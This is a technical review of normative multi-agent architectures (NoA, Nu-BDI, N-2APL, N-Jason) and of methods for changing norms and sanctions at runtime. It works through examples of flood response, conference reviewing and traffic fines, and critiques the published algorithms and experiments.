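| Change | Moves that fulfil the obligation | Of these, allowed | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0 | inconsistent |
| forbid moving `a` only from `s` | 2 | 2 | strong |
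| oblige the agent to move any block | 8 | 4 | weak |
| permit moving `a` from `r` to `u` | 2 | 1 | weak |
| permit moving `a` from `r` to anywhere | 2 | 2 | strong |

Widening the obligation removes the formal conflict, but the agent could then comply by moving block `b`, which may not help whoever wanted `a` moved. The other changes keep the original task and relax the prohibition. A NoA agent can identify which norms block it, but can't change a contract on its own. The laboratory has to ask the company either to allow disclosure or to pay for the commercial service.

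Kollingbaum and colleagues argue that designers can't ensure an agent will be free of norm conflicts, even in simple scenarios. An agent may join a new organisation or sign another contract, and nobody will have checked the new norms against its existing ones. It therefore makes sense to design agents that can keep working when their norms conflict.

### Narrowing a norm to remove a conflict

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2009) proposed resolving conflicts between norms by changing their scope. As Meneguzzi and colleagues describe it, the method adjusts the constraints on the norms' variables so that the norms no longer overlap. It can follow different legal principles for choosing which norm to preserve, such as preferring the one issued by the higher authority or the more recent one.

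Suppose one norm obliges an emergency service to send a crew from area 2, 3 or 4, and another forbids it to take crews from areas 4 to 6. The norms overlap at area 4, so the method can narrow either the prohibition to areas 5 and 6 or the obligation to areas 2 and 3. If the prohibition comes from the higher authority, the method narrows the obligation, which does little harm because two areas remain. But if the prohibition also covered areas 2 and 3, narrowing the obligation would effectively repeal it, and the choice of principle for deciding which norm to narrow would matter a great deal.

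Meneguzzi and colleagues build on this work to define a conflict between an obligation and a prohibition. Roughly, two norms conflict if they apply to the same agent and at least one action satisfies the constraints of both. The paper also says that an agent with conflicting norms will violate one of them whatever it does. This doesn't follow from the definition, since the emergency service can send a crew from area 2 and comply with both norms. NoA's consistency levels are more informative because they distinguish an obligation that the agent can still fulfil lawfully from one it can't.

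### Nu-BDI: constraints on individual steps

In *Nu-BDI*, Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues aim to restrict plans more precisely than by suppressing them. Each norm has conditions for when it starts and ends, and can limit the values of an action's variables, so one norm can cover a range of areas or prices.

Their example involves software assistants that help emergency teams during a flood. In AgentSpeak notation, one of the plans is:

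```
+level(X, medium) : high_risk(X)
    <- isolate(X);
       evacuate(X, Y);
       reroute(X, Z).
```

When flooding in a high-risk area `X` reaches a medium level, the team closes the area, moves everyone to area `Y` and reroutes traffic through area `Z`. One general norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another requires traffic rerouted around an unsafe area to go through one of the next three areas in numerical order.

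Suppose these produce three detached norms: the agent must not evacuate people to area 3 or to area 6, and must reroute traffic around area 2 through area 3, 4 or 5. The agent goes through the plan one step at a time and adds the constraints that follow from each norm. It negates the constraint of a prohibition and keeps that of an obligation as it is:

```
isolate(X)        // no constraint
evacuate(X, Y)    // Y != 3 and Y != 6
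reroute(X, Z)     // 3 <= Z <= 5
```

The agent then combines the constraints into an annotation for the whole plan, so that it can check them before it starts. Otherwise, it might close the area and only then discover that it couldn't lawfully evacuate anyone. If the flood is in area 2, evacuating to area 4 and rerouting through area 5 satisfies all the constraints, but evacuating to area 3 or rerouting through area 7 violates at least one. The plan stays in the library, and only some ways of carrying it out count as violations.

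The number of checks grows with the number of plans times the number of steps per plan times the number of norms. For example, 100 plans with ten steps each and 20 norms would require 20,000 checks, each fairly simple.

However, the published algorithm has two errors that can make the constraints stricter than the norms, so that it rules out plans that comply with every norm. To negate a prohibition with several constraints, it negates each one and requires all the results to hold. A ban on evacuating to areas 3 to 6 therefore becomes the requirement that `Y` be both below 3 and above 6, which is impossible. The negated constraints should be joined by "or". The algorithm also doesn't record that the limit on rerouting came from a norm about area 2, so if another flood hit area 7, the agent would still have to send the traffic through areas 3 to 5. Both errors are easy to correct.

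### Nu-BDI: ranking plans by simulation

Annotations also miss norms that come into force because of the plan itself. In the 2015 version, Meneguzzi and colleagues address this by having the agent simulate each option before choosing one. The agent works out how each action would change its beliefs, updates the norms after each step, and counts the norms the option would fulfil or violate.

In the worked example, area 1 is flooded and areas 2 to 5 are available. The agent has to isolate area 1, evacuate its residents and send in an emergency crew from another area. No area is unsafe at the start, so the ban on evacuating to unsafe areas isn't yet in force, but isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. An agent that checked only the norms in force at the start would allow evacuation to area 2, whereas the simulation reveals the violation. The other norm requires the crew to come from area 2, 3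 or 4.

The agent ranks its options by the formula

utility = *base* + *f* · *w<sub>f</sub>* − *v* · *w<sub>v</sub>*

Here *base* is the value of achieving the plan's goals, *f* and *v* are the numbers of norms fulfilled and violated, and *w<sub>f</sub>* and *w<sub>v</sub>* are their weights. In the example, the base value is 0 and both weights are 1. The plan requires the crew's area to have a higher number than the evacuation area, which leaves six options:

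| Evacuate to | Crew from | Evacuation norm | Crew norm | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and sends the crew from area 4. It could still violate a norm if the benefit were large enough. If evacuating to area 2 had a base value of 3 because it was much quicker, the first option would have a utility of 3 and the agent would choose it.

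The example also shows a weakness in the formula, which counts violations without distinguishing between norms. If the crew in area 4 were unavailable, three of the four remaining options would have a utility of 0, even though one sends residents to an unsafe area and the other two only send a crew from slightly too far away. Giving each norm its own weight would fix this, but someone would have to choose the weights. The same problem arises when one norm requires an action and another forbids it. Acting and refraining each fulfil one norm and violate the other, so with equal weights only the base values can decide between them.

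The simulation assumes that actions always succeed and have the effects the agent expects. If a crew gets stuck in traffic, the plan that looked best could therefore violate a norm. The agent counts an unfulfilled obligation as a violation only if the obligation expires before the plan ends. Otherwise, an agent that puts it off only misses the reward.

There is little evidence of how well Nu-BDI performs. Meneguzzi and colleagues say that they tested it on a hypothetical evacuation and that empirical testing supports their claim that it needs only a reasonable amount of computation. But the 2015 article describes no experimental set-up, reports no running times, numbers of agents or comparisons with other architectures, and leaves detailed complexity analysis to future work. The earlier paper reports no experiments either. The utilities in the table come from a worked example, so they don't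 show how well the method performs with large plan libraries or many norms.

### Do plan filters restrict agents too much?

Meneguzzi and colleagues object that earlier architectures limit an agent's autonomy more than the norms themselves require. They complain that the filters exclude plans that violate no norm and also prevent agents from deliberately violating one.

The flood example supports the first complaint. Suppose a Normative AgentSpeak(L) agent accepts a norm against evacuating to area 2, and the norm applies to every instance of the plan. The agent loses all six options, although three of them evacuate people to area 3 or 4. The designer could instead write a norm for each forbidden instance, which is manageable with five areas but not with thousands of possible prices or speeds.

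However, this problem comes from coarse norms, and a filter can be precise. A corrected version of Nu-BDI's annotations would exclude only the violating instances. Meneguzzi and colleagues first describe a plan selection method that uses the annotations this way, then add the option of violating norms.

The second complaint is harder to accept as stated. A filter that excludes only the action a norm forbids takes away nothing that the norm allowed. It restricts the agent more than the norm requires only if agents are supposed to be free to violate norms and accept the consequences, as they are under 2OPL's fines. Whether they should have that freedom depends on the system. Meneguzzi and colleagues describe autonomous vehicles at a disaster site, where a vehicle might justifiably break a navigation rule to reach a critically ill survivor. A designer who can't tolerate a violation has no reason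 to give agents this freedom, but shouldn't rely on a filter inside the agent either, since another programmer can remove it.

Conflicts between norms provide a better argument against filters. In NoA's block example, a filter excludes both moves that would fulfil the obligation, so the agent violates the obligation instead of the prohibition. The filter gives the prohibition priority, and would do so even if the obligation were to rescue someone. An agent that keeps the prohibited moves as options can at least compare the two violations.

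The later version of NoA already met this objection by labelling forbidden actions but leaving them available. Nu-BDI adds finer constraints and a specific rule for choosing. It can also act as a filter. If the programmer sets the base values and the reward for compliance to zero and discards any plan with negative utility, the agent avoids every violation it can foresee. The programmer can therefore decide how much freedom to give the agent.

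But this makes the agent's decisions only as sensible as the numbers its programmer supplies. The formula doesn't connect the weight of a violation to how the organisation would respond to it. With a violation weight of 1, a passenger agent would treat a fine of 10 euros and a fine of 1,000 euros alike.

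## N-2APL: an agent that decides whether a sanction is worth accepting

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, an extension of the BDI language 2APL for agents that work under an organisation like those written in 2OPL. In N-2APL, unlike in Nu-BDI, how much an agent loses by breaking a norm depends on the sanction that the organisation would impose. The agent also considers how long its plans take, because lack of time alone may force it to break a norm.

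### From a norm to a goal

The main example in the paper is an agent that has agreed to review papers for conferences. The conference's norm has the same four parts as the obligation to buy a ticket before the next stop (condition, required state, deadline and sanction), and also names the agent *ι*:

⟨*c*, O(*ι*, *o*), *d*, *s*⟩

In slightly simplified notation, the norm for a reviewer `r` and a paper `p` is

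⟨`collecting & assigned(p,r)`, O(`r`, `reviewed(p)`), `notification`, `blacklisted(r)`⟩

While the conference is collecting reviews, a reviewer assigned a paper must return the review before the notification phase starts or be blacklisted.

Once the conference assigns the paper, the condition is true, and the organisation sends the agent a detached obligation:

`obligation(r, reviewed(p), friday_5pm, blacklisted(r))`

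The agent adds `reviewed(p)` to its goals with Friday at 5 p.m. as the deadline. It then looks for a suitable plan, as it would for a goal of its own. The priority of the new goal is the importance of avoiding the blacklist.

A prohibition has F in place of O. It restricts the agent's plans rather than producing a goal, because there is nothing to achieve. The agent knows the expected effects of each external action, and a plan violates the prohibition if any of its actions is expected to bring about the forbidden state. If avoiding the sanction matters more than the plan's goal, the agent drops the plan. The agent is sanctioned once for missing an obligation but every time it violates a prohibition. For example, a conference with an eight-page limit rejects every longer paper that an author submits.

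The agent complies only to avoid sanctions. Alechina and colleagues explicitly don't assume that agents find obligations desirable. Two obligations with the same sanction are therefore equally important to the agent, even if the conference cares much more about one of them. The agent also gives up on an obligation once it can't meet the deadline, since the sanction will follow anyway.

This can produce results that nobody wants, since most organisers would rather have a review an hour late than not at all. Some earlier agent architectures let a task keep part of its value after the deadline, but Alechina and colleagues point out that these don't support norms. The designer of an N-2APL system could get a similar effect by adding a second norm that obliges a blacklisted reviewer to deliver within a day or face a heavier sanction.

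The programmer ranks the agent's goals and the possible sanctions in a single order. An agent that ranks every obligation above its own goals is "social" and one that does the reverse is "selfish", as in BOID. In the worst case, a selfish agent incurs every sanction in the system.

### Scheduling two reviews and an emergency

Here is an invented program for the reviewer, again in simplified notation. Times are in hours, and lower numbers mean higher priority.

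```
Goals:
    emergency_over : 4

Preferences:
    emergency_over        -> 1
    blacklisted(major)    -> 2
    blacklisted(workshop) -> 3

PG-rules:
    emergency_over
        <- true | [ deal_with_emergency ]  : 3
    reviewed(major)
        <- true | [ write_review(major) ]  : 4
    reviewed(workshop)
        <- true | [ write_review(workshop) ] : 2
```

The agent has to deal with an emergency by hour 4. Each rule gives a goal, a condition on the agent's beliefs (here always true), a plan and the plan's duration. Square brackets mark a plan as *atomic*, so it can't run at the same time as another atomic plan. Writing a review takes the agent's full attention, so it can't write two at once. It could still eat lunch and travel while writing a review, because those plans are not atomic.

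The reviews are missing from the list of goals because the obligations come from outside. Suppose that both arrive at hour 0 and are due at hour 8. The agent now has three atomic plans, which need nine hours in total, and the scheduling algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes the plans in order of priority, starting with the highest.
2. It rejects a plan that violates a prohibition of higher priority than the plan's goal.
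3. A plan that isn't atomic can start immediately, as long as it will finish by its deadline.
4. An atomic plan goes into the schedule in order of deadline, after any plan with the same or an earlier deadline. Plans with later deadlines move back to make room.
5. If every plan in the schedule still meets its deadline, the new plan stays. If not, the algorithm rejects it.

| Plan, in order of priority | Duration | Due | Proposed time | Result |
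|---|---|---|---|---|
| emergency | 3 | 4 | 0 to 3 | accepted |
| major review | 4 | 8 | 3 to 7 | accepted |
| workshop review | 2 | 8 | 7 to 9 | rejected |

The workshop review would finish an hour late, so the agent drops it and accepts a place on the workshop's blacklist.

The agent chooses which plans to schedule by priority, but it runs them in deadline order. If the lowest-priority task took one hour and was due at hour 1, the agent would do it first. The emergency would then run from hour 1 to hour 4 and the major review from hour 4 to hour 8, and all three would be on time.

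The agent can also abandon a plan it has already started. Suppose it starts the workshop review at hour 0, and the emergency arises at hour 1. If it finished the review first, it would not finish dealing with the emergency until hour 5, so it stops reviewing and loses that hour of work. If the deadline for the emergency were hour 5, the agent could finish the review first.

The printed algorithm has a small error in how it delays plans to make room for a new one. It changes their start times before checking whether the new plan fits, and doesn't restore them if it rejects the plan. For instance, if the workshop review were due at hour 2, the algorithm would delay the emergency to hour 2. It would then reject the review because the emergency would finish at hour 5, but the emergency would keep its later start time. An implementation needs to restore the original times.

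A harder problem is that the agent needs to know how long each plan takes. Alechina and colleagues assume that durations are fixed and known in advance, which is more plausible for a robot moving between two shelves than for an agent writing a review. If the major review took five and a half hours, the agent would finish it half an hour late and incur both sanctions, even though it had time to write the workshop review instead.

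### What the agent can work out quickly

An agent that keeps receiving obligations must be able to revise its schedule quickly. The paper's theorems establish how good a schedule it can find without excessive computation. The negative results assume that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

Alechina and colleagues call a set of plans *optimal* if the agent can finish all of them on time and no other such set is better. A better set has a higher total priority if priorities are numbers, or more high-priority plans if they are a ranking. Finding an optimal set is NP-complete. If every task has the same deadline, for example, the agent has to solve the knapsack problem of choosing items with different weights and values for a bag that can't hold them all. Their first theorem therefore states that no agent with tractable deliberation can always choose an optimal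 set.

They settle for a weaker standard. A set of plans is *preference-maximal* if the agent can finish all of them on time and has at least one of these reasons for leaving out each of the others:

- The agent couldn't finish the plan on time even if it did nothing else.
- The plan doesn't fit alongside some of the chosen plans, all of which are at least as important.
- The plan violates a prohibition that is at least as important.

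The workshop review is an example of the second reason. The third allows the agent to leave out a plan that violates an important prohibition but doesn't require it to, so an agent could violate every prohibition and still count as rational under the printed definition. The algorithm, however, rejects a plan if the prohibition has the higher priority.

By the second theorem, the algorithm always finds a preference-maximal set, in time that grows with the square of the number of plans. Doubling the number of plans makes scheduling take about four times as long, which is manageable.

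Alechina and colleagues illustrate what is lost under the weaker standard with three atomic plans of equal priority. The second and third fit in the same schedule, but the first doesn't fit with either. For example, all three might be due at hour 8, with the first taking seven hours and the others three hours each. The only optimal choice is to do the second and third. But the first plan on its own is also preference-maximal, because neither of the others can be added to it and neither has a higher priority. An agent that considers the first plan before the others will therefore complete one task instead of two.

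The algorithm doesn't specify an order for plans of equal priority. When such plans also share a deadline, starting with the shortest would solve the problem. The problem doesn't arise when every plan has a different priority, because the agent takes the most important plan that fits, then the next most important that fits with it, and so on. No other set is better by that ranking. The weaker standard therefore leaves the agent worse off only when priorities tie.

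### Why prohibitions can't expire

The prohibitions that an N-2APL agent receives have no deadlines. The third theorem shows that if they did, deliberation would become intractable even under the weaker standard.

A prohibition that ends at hour 1 gives some plans an earliest start time. Suppose an agent may not enter an office before hour 1, and has a one-hour errand there due at hour 2 and a four-hour review to write by hour 8. If it starts the review immediately, it will miss the errand's deadline. It should wait an hour, run the errand and then write the review. This is easy to see with only two tasks, but working in order of deadline no longer suffices. In general, scheduling tasks that have both earliest start times and deadlines is strongly NP-complete.

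The remaining theorems justify three restrictions on how plans run. In N-2APL, a plan is either entirely atomic or entirely non-atomic. Atomic plans can run alongside non-atomic ones, and external actions in different non-atomic plans can happen at the same time. If a designer drops any of these restrictions, either the agent may commit to plans that it later has to abandon, or its deliberation becomes intractable.

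The restriction on atomic plans can be awkward for the programmer. For example, a plan might be to send a paper to a colleague, wait a day for comments and then write the review. Only the writing needs the agent's full attention, but the programmer has to mark the entire plan as atomic, which stops the agent from writing any other review that day. Splitting the plan into two goals would avoid this, but the agent would then schedule them separately and might drop the second after completing the first.

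### Sanctions that don't add up

Fast deliberation also depends on how the agent compares sanctions. Alechina and colleagues assume an *ordinal* ranking, which gives the order of importance but not the size of the differences. They note that it may be impossible to say whether a late review for a major conference is as bad as late reviews for two workshops.

N-2APL requires the agent to prefer avoiding one high-priority sanction to avoiding any number of lower-priority ones. The agent will therefore write the major review even if it could write two workshop reviews, or twenty very short ones, in the same four hours.

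An N-2APL agent can pay more in fines than necessary because it ranks them individually and cannot add them up. Suppose it has eight hours and five atomic tasks, each of which would avoid a fine. One task takes all eight hours and avoids a fine of 50 euros, while the other four take two hours each and avoid 20 euros each. If the agent ranks larger fines above smaller ones, it does the single task and pays 80 euros. Doing the other four would reduce the total to 50 euros.

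Prohibitions have a similar problem. The algorithm compares a plan's goal only with the most important prohibition that the plan violates. If catching a train ranks just above avoiding a 10 euro fine, the agent will accept a plan that breaks ten different rules with that fine, for a total of 100 euros. The algorithm also doesn't detect repeated violations of the same prohibition, because it checks only whether the forbidden state is among the plan's effects.

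An ordinal ranking works well when a few consequences are far more serious than the rest, as when an agent weighs a family emergency against being blacklisted. It makes much less sense for fines in the same currency, which the agent can add up.

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, use numbers instead. Each goal has a value and each violation has a cost, and the agent chooses a plan with the highest

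utility = total value of the goals achieved − total cost of the violations

In their example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. One norm forbids building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock, at a cost of 5 per violation. The other requires the agent to stop distributing water within two time units of detecting poison, at a cost of 10. They compare three plans:

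| Plan | Goals achieved | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hospital | none | 25 |
| 2 | hospital and camp | shelter norm, twice | 25 + 18 − 10 = 33 |
| 3 | hospital and camp | none | 43 |

The agent chooses the third plan, which complies with both norms. If that plan weren't available, it would choose the second over the first, and so violate a norm twice to build the camp.

An N-2APL agent that ranked the camp above the shelter sanction would also accept those violations. The two approaches lead to different decisions if the camp is worth only 8. The sanctions for two violations total 10, so an agent that adds them up would give up the camp. An N-2APL agent would compare 8 with the sanction of 5 for a single violation and build the camp.

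As with Nu-BDI's weights, someone has to choose these numbers, and small changes in them can change the plan. Maximising a total is also what makes optimal deliberation intractable in the first theorem. Shams and colleagues implemented their method in Answer Set Programming, in which the programmer describes the conditions for a solution and a solver searches for every solution that meets them. They prove that the method finds the correct plans, but present it as a proof of concept. Their agent also has more to compute than an N-2APL agent, because it generates plans from individual actions instead of choosing from plans that its programmer has written.

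Shams and colleagues list N-2APL among the approaches in which agents mostly aim to comply. This is misleading, because an N-2APL agent complies only when avoiding the sanction is worth it. The reviewer's agent, for example, violates the workshop's norm without any bias towards compliance.

### Sanctions that may not follow

Neither approach takes into account that the organisation may fail to detect a violation. In N-2APL, an agent that misses a deadline expects the sanction with certainty. That expectation is correct under the basic version of 2OPL, where the organisation observes every action, but not where monitors see only part of what happens.

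Suppose a passenger can save 2.50 euros by travelling without a ticket, and the fine is 10 euros. If *p* is the probability of detection, the expected fine is 10*p*. An agent that cares only about its average costs buys a ticket if

10*p* > 2.50, or *p* > 0.25

The agent therefore complies only if the inspectors catch more than one in four fare dodgers. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be more than 25 euros for the agent to comply.

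An N-2APL agent can't make this calculation, because an ordinal ranking has no numbers to multiply by a probability. If it ranks the fine above the saving, it will always buy a ticket, even where there are no inspectors. The station's operator might welcome this, but the passenger's owner has a reason to program the agent to rank the fine below the saving on lines with few inspections. However, Alechina and colleagues assume that the ranking stays the same while the agent runs, so the agent couldn't adjust it after seeing an inspector.

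### N-2APL agents in a 2OPL organisation

The first implementation of N-2APL came with a connection to 2OPL. *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, links the two through a *tuple space*, a shared store in which programs leave records for one another. The organisation writes detached norms and sanctions to the store, and each agent is notified when a new norm applies to it. Agents' actions also leave records there, and the organisation checks these for violations.

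In the prototype, an agent's move action writes the new position directly to the store. Unlike in the train-station program, the organisation doesn't calculate the effects of actions itself, so its judgements are only as reliable as these records.

The organisation must also accept some limits on its norms so that the agents can reason about them quickly. It can't issue prohibitions that expire, such as "no boarding until nine o'clock", for the reason given in the third theorem. It must also state deadlines as times on a common clock.

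Dybalova and colleagues tested the framework on GeoSense, a game played on a map of a real place. A virtual truck carries radioactive waste and tries to avoid detection. Pursuers take readings, which are higher near the truck, and coordinators tell them where to look by placing virtual coins on the map. A pursuer who receives a coin has 15 seconds to take a reading there or loses 300 points. The truck loses 500 points for entering a forbidden area.

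The truck's program ranks reaching its destination first, avoiding the loss of 500 points second, and dropping some of its waste to confuse the pursuers third. According to Dybalova and colleagues, the truck will enter a forbidden area if it must do so to reach its destination, but not to drop waste.

Whether the truck "has to" enter the forbidden area depends on the plans the programmer gave it. The scheduling algorithm compares a plan with the prohibition but doesn't look for another route. If the truck's only applicable plan goes through the forbidden area, the truck follows it even if there is a safe way around.

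The same program shows a drawback of the ordinal ranking. As written, the norm creates a separate prohibition for each forbidden square. The truck would lose 1,500 points for crossing three of them, although it starts with only 1,000. It still treats this as a single sanction of 500 points, which it has already decided to accept.

The implementation handles prohibitions less well than the design does. In her thesis, *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, Dybalova (2017) reports that an agent can recognise a forbidden state only while carrying out a plan, not when scheduling it. An agent may therefore start a plan without knowing that a later step will violate a norm. The truck example shows how agents should weigh prohibitions, but it isn't good evidence that the implemented agents do so before starting a plan.

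Dybalova also notes that the programmer has to list every possible sanction in the agent's program, even though the norms arrive later. An agent that moves to a new organisation has no priority for any sanction that its program doesn't list.

### N-Jason: acting on unfamiliar norms

N-Jason, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2014, is designed to cope with norms the programmer didn't anticipate. As Shams and colleagues describe it, an N-Jason agent can recognise a new norm while it is running, and the norm can trigger a plan if it concerns an action the agent already knows. For example, an agent that can take readings could respond to a new obligation to take one at noon, but not to an obligation to repair a sensor if it had no plan for repairs.

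In N-Jason, an extension of Jason, programmers can attach priorities to plans, and the agent uses these along with deadlines to decide what to do first. The scheduling method comes from AgentSpeak(RT), an earlier language that Alechina and Logan developed with Konstantin Vikhorev for agents with deadlines. AgentSpeak(RT) doesn't support norms, so N-Jason adds them to an existing scheduler, while N-2APL's scheduler is built around sanctions.

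To make its decision, an agent needs to recognise a norm and determine how important it is. A priority that the programmer assigned to a plan in advance may not match the sanction in a new organisation.

### Surrounding a coin as a team

Some tasks in GeoSense need several pursuers. Dybalova's *normHACing* gives a 2OPL norm that requires four pursuers to occupy the squares north, south, east and west of a coin within 15 time units. If they fail, the group loses 300 points.

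This norm doesn't specify which pursuer should go where. In her thesis design, one member of the group, the *responsible agent*, divides the task into individual obligations. A policy determines how to divide the sanction if the group fails.

Dividing the sanction makes it harder for an agent to decide whether to comply. Dybalova considers four agents who face a total penalty of 1,000 points. If all four fail to do their part, each loses 250 points, but if only one fails, it loses the full 1,000. An agent therefore can't rank the sanction without predicting what the others will do.

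Suppose each agent has a private goal worth 500 points to it. If it expects the others to comply, it should comply too, because it would lose 1,000 points by defecting. If it expects them all to defect, it should also defect, because it would lose only 250. Either expectation can prove correct if all four agents share it, so under the same norm the agents could surround the coin or not even try.

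The programmer has to supply the expectation of what others will do. An agent that Dybalova calls optimistic assumes that nobody else will do their part and counts only the smallest penalty, while a pessimistic agent assumes that everyone else will and counts the largest. All the agents in her prototype are pessimistic, partly so that their intentions wouldn't confuse human players. This makes them reliable teammates, but it avoids the difficult case of adjusting the penalty they count in response to what the others are doing.

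### Experiments with people

Dybalova wanted to find out whether norms could coordinate teams of people and software agents. GeoSense was unsuitable because errors in the players' GPS positions were common, so an organisation could not fairly punish them for being in the wrong place. She instead used Colored Trails, a computer game played on a board of coloured tiles.

To move to a tile, a player needs a chip of the same colour. In her version, the members of a team had to surround a chosen tile and could ask one another for chips. A coordinator, either a person or a software agent, gave each member a position. In some games, the coordinator could also forbid a player to use tiles of a certain colour or oblige players to accept requests for chips, with a sanction for refusing. The players read these norms in English rather than in code.

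She recruited 20 participants and ran two studies, making adjustments after the first. She concludes that norms can coordinate mixed teams and change how much freedom their members have in different situations. But people didn't seem to enjoy a game in which they could lose points under the norms but got no reward for complying.

Unlike the theorems, the studies examined whether people understood the norms, whether coordinators could use them to direct a team, and whether players behaved differently under a human coordinator than under a software one. None of the research questions concerned how N-2APL agents compare with agents that always comply or that ignore sanctions. The results therefore support using norms to instruct a mixed team, but they don't establish that agents make better decisions when they can choose to accept a sanction.

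## Changing the norms, and disobedience as a reason to change them

An organisation can detect every violation, impose every sanction correctly and still do harm, because the norm itself may be bad. The designer may have misjudged it at the start, or circumstances may have changed since. Suppose a train operator requires passengers who board without a ticket to buy one from the machine on the train before the next stop. If the machine breaks down, the operator will fine passengers who cannot comply.

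### Programming a change in advance

Some passengers already have obligations under the old norm, which is a problem if the operator stops the system to edit it. *Programming Norm Change* (Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer, 2010) instead lets the designer write rules that change norms while the system runs. These rules can alter general norms or detached norms already in force.

Here is an invented example in simplified notation, where `P` stands for any passenger:

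```
# for passengers who board from now on
if machine_broken:
    replace norm (in_train, O(ticket), at_next_stop, fined10)
    with    norm (in_train, O(ticket), at_terminus,  fined10)

# for passengers who are already on board
if machine_broken:
    replace obligation (P, ticket, at_next_stop, fined10)
    with    obligation (P, ticket, at_terminus,  fined10)
```

Ann boards without a ticket just before the breakdown, and Ben does the same just after it. Suppose the designer has written only the first rule, which doesn't change existing obligations. Ben has until the terminus, where there is a working machine, to buy a ticket. Ann still has to buy one before the next stop, so she gets a fine for doing what Ben is allowed to do. The second rule would give her the new deadline too.

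When the machine works again, the operator will want to restore the old norm. By then Ben may be a minute from the next stop, and a rule that shortened his deadline could make him miss it through no fault of his own. An N-2APL agent might also have built its whole schedule around the later deadline. Relaxing an obligation already in force is usually harmless, but tightening one can leave an agent no way to comply, so here the designer should change only the general norm and leave existing obligations unchanged.

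The designer also has to check when the organisation detaches norms. If it detaches them whenever their conditions hold, rather than only when the conditions become true, the new norm would also apply to Ann. With only the first rule, she would then have two obligations and could incur two fines.

Neither rule helps passengers who paid a fine before the organisation learned of the breakdown. Refunding them would require another rule. Lawyers similarly distinguish abrogating a law, which ends it for the future, from annulling it, which can also undo its past effects.

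Programmed changes work only for situations that the designer foresaw. The designer had to anticipate that a ticket machine might break and to know that the terminus was a sensible new deadline.

### Revising sanctions from data

*Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) describes a mechanism that needs less foresight. The designer specifies what the system should achieve, and the mechanism adjusts a norm's sanction until the system does. The test case is a simulated two-lane ring road. The city council wants cars to complete a lap quickly and few of them to be at a standstill. Its only norm is a speed limit with a fine.

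The mechanism observes the context, which is whether traffic is light or heavy and whether a stationary car blocks the outer lane. It also observes whether drivers obey the speed limit and whether the system meets each objective. It stores what it learns in a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. The mechanism can then estimate, for example, how likely cars are to keep moving in heavy traffic when drivers speed.

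It also models the drivers. Cautious drivers prefer to go slowly. The other three types prefer to go fast, and will pay a fine of at most 0, 1 or 2 units to do so. If all four types are equally common, a fine of 0 leaves 75% of drivers with a reason to break the limit, a fine of 1 leaves 50%, a fine of 2 leaves 25%, and a fine of 3 leaves none. These are upper bounds on the share who actually speed, because a driver stuck in a queue can't.

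For a given context, the probability of meeting the objectives *O* is

P(*O*) = P(*O* | obeyed) · P(obeyed) + P(*O* | violated) · P(violated)

If the probability that the system meets its objectives is below a chosen threshold, the mechanism revises the fine. Dell'Anna and colleagues propose two strategies for revising it. Suppose the probability is 0.9 when drivers obey the speed limit and 0.5 when they don't. The fine is 1 and half the drivers speed, so the overall probability is 0.7, but the council wants 0.9.

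- The *synergy* strategy works out only the direction of the change. Obedience helps here, so it tries the nearest higher fine that it hasn't tried yet, which is 2.
- The *sensitivity* strategy also estimates the size of the change. Reducing violations by 10 percentage points adds 4 points to the probability of success. The system is 20 points short, so violations have to fall by 50 points, to zero. The strategy therefore goes straight to a fine of 3.

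If the data show that the system does better when drivers break the limit, both strategies can lower the fine.

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested six scenarios, combining speed limits of 3 and 8 metres per second with three populations of drivers: an even mix of the four types, one with 75% cautious drivers, and one with 75% of the drivers who would pay most. Light traffic had 40 cars and heavy traffic had 100. Four possible fines in each of four contexts gave 256 configurations. Each strategy started once from every configuration and searched until it found one that met the objectives often enough. For comparison, three uninformed searches tried nearby configurations without using the data.

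| Strategy | Average steps, all scenarios | Average steps, 75% cautious drivers and a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| sensitivity | 4.98 | 14.13 |
| synergy | 14.73 | 50.00 |
| uninformed, 10 nearest configurations | 31.48 | 28.94 |
| uninformed, 20 nearest configurations | 36.25 | 41.14 |
| uninformed, all within a total distance of 8 | 209.44 | 236.44 |

The sensitivity strategy did well, but the uninformed searches are a weak baseline. With an even mix of drivers and a limit of 3, 73 of the 256 configurations were good enough, so picking at random would find one in about three and a half tries on average. The best uninformed search took 8.73 steps, and synergy took 15.80. With mostly high-paying drivers and a limit of 8, 65 configurations qualified. Random picking would take about four tries, and sensitivity took 6.02 steps. The comparison is rough because the published figures include backtracking.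 The clearest evidence for the sensitivity strategy comes from scenarios where good configurations were rare. It took 2.25 steps where only 17 qualified, and random picking would have taken about 14.

The scenario in the table's last column had only ten good configurations, and all of them required some drivers to break the limit. In light traffic with an obstacle, for instance, between 9% and 17% had to violate it. The limit was 3 metres per second, about 11 kilometres per hour, so it isn't surprising that full compliance caused problems. The mechanism found a fine at which the right number of drivers would speed. This works, but it reserves the faster speed for those most willing to pay. The obvious remedy is a higher limit, which a mechanism that can change only the sanction can't provide. A later paper by Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in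 Multi-Agent Systems*, uses data from the running system to create and revise the norms themselves, specifically conditional prohibitions with deadlines.

The results also depend on two generous assumptions: that the organisation detects every violation, and that the simulated drivers follow exactly the preferences the mechanism attributes to them. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz) extends the method to several norms at once and defends the second assumption by suggesting that agents could declare their preferences before entering a system, or that the organisation could learn them from behaviour.

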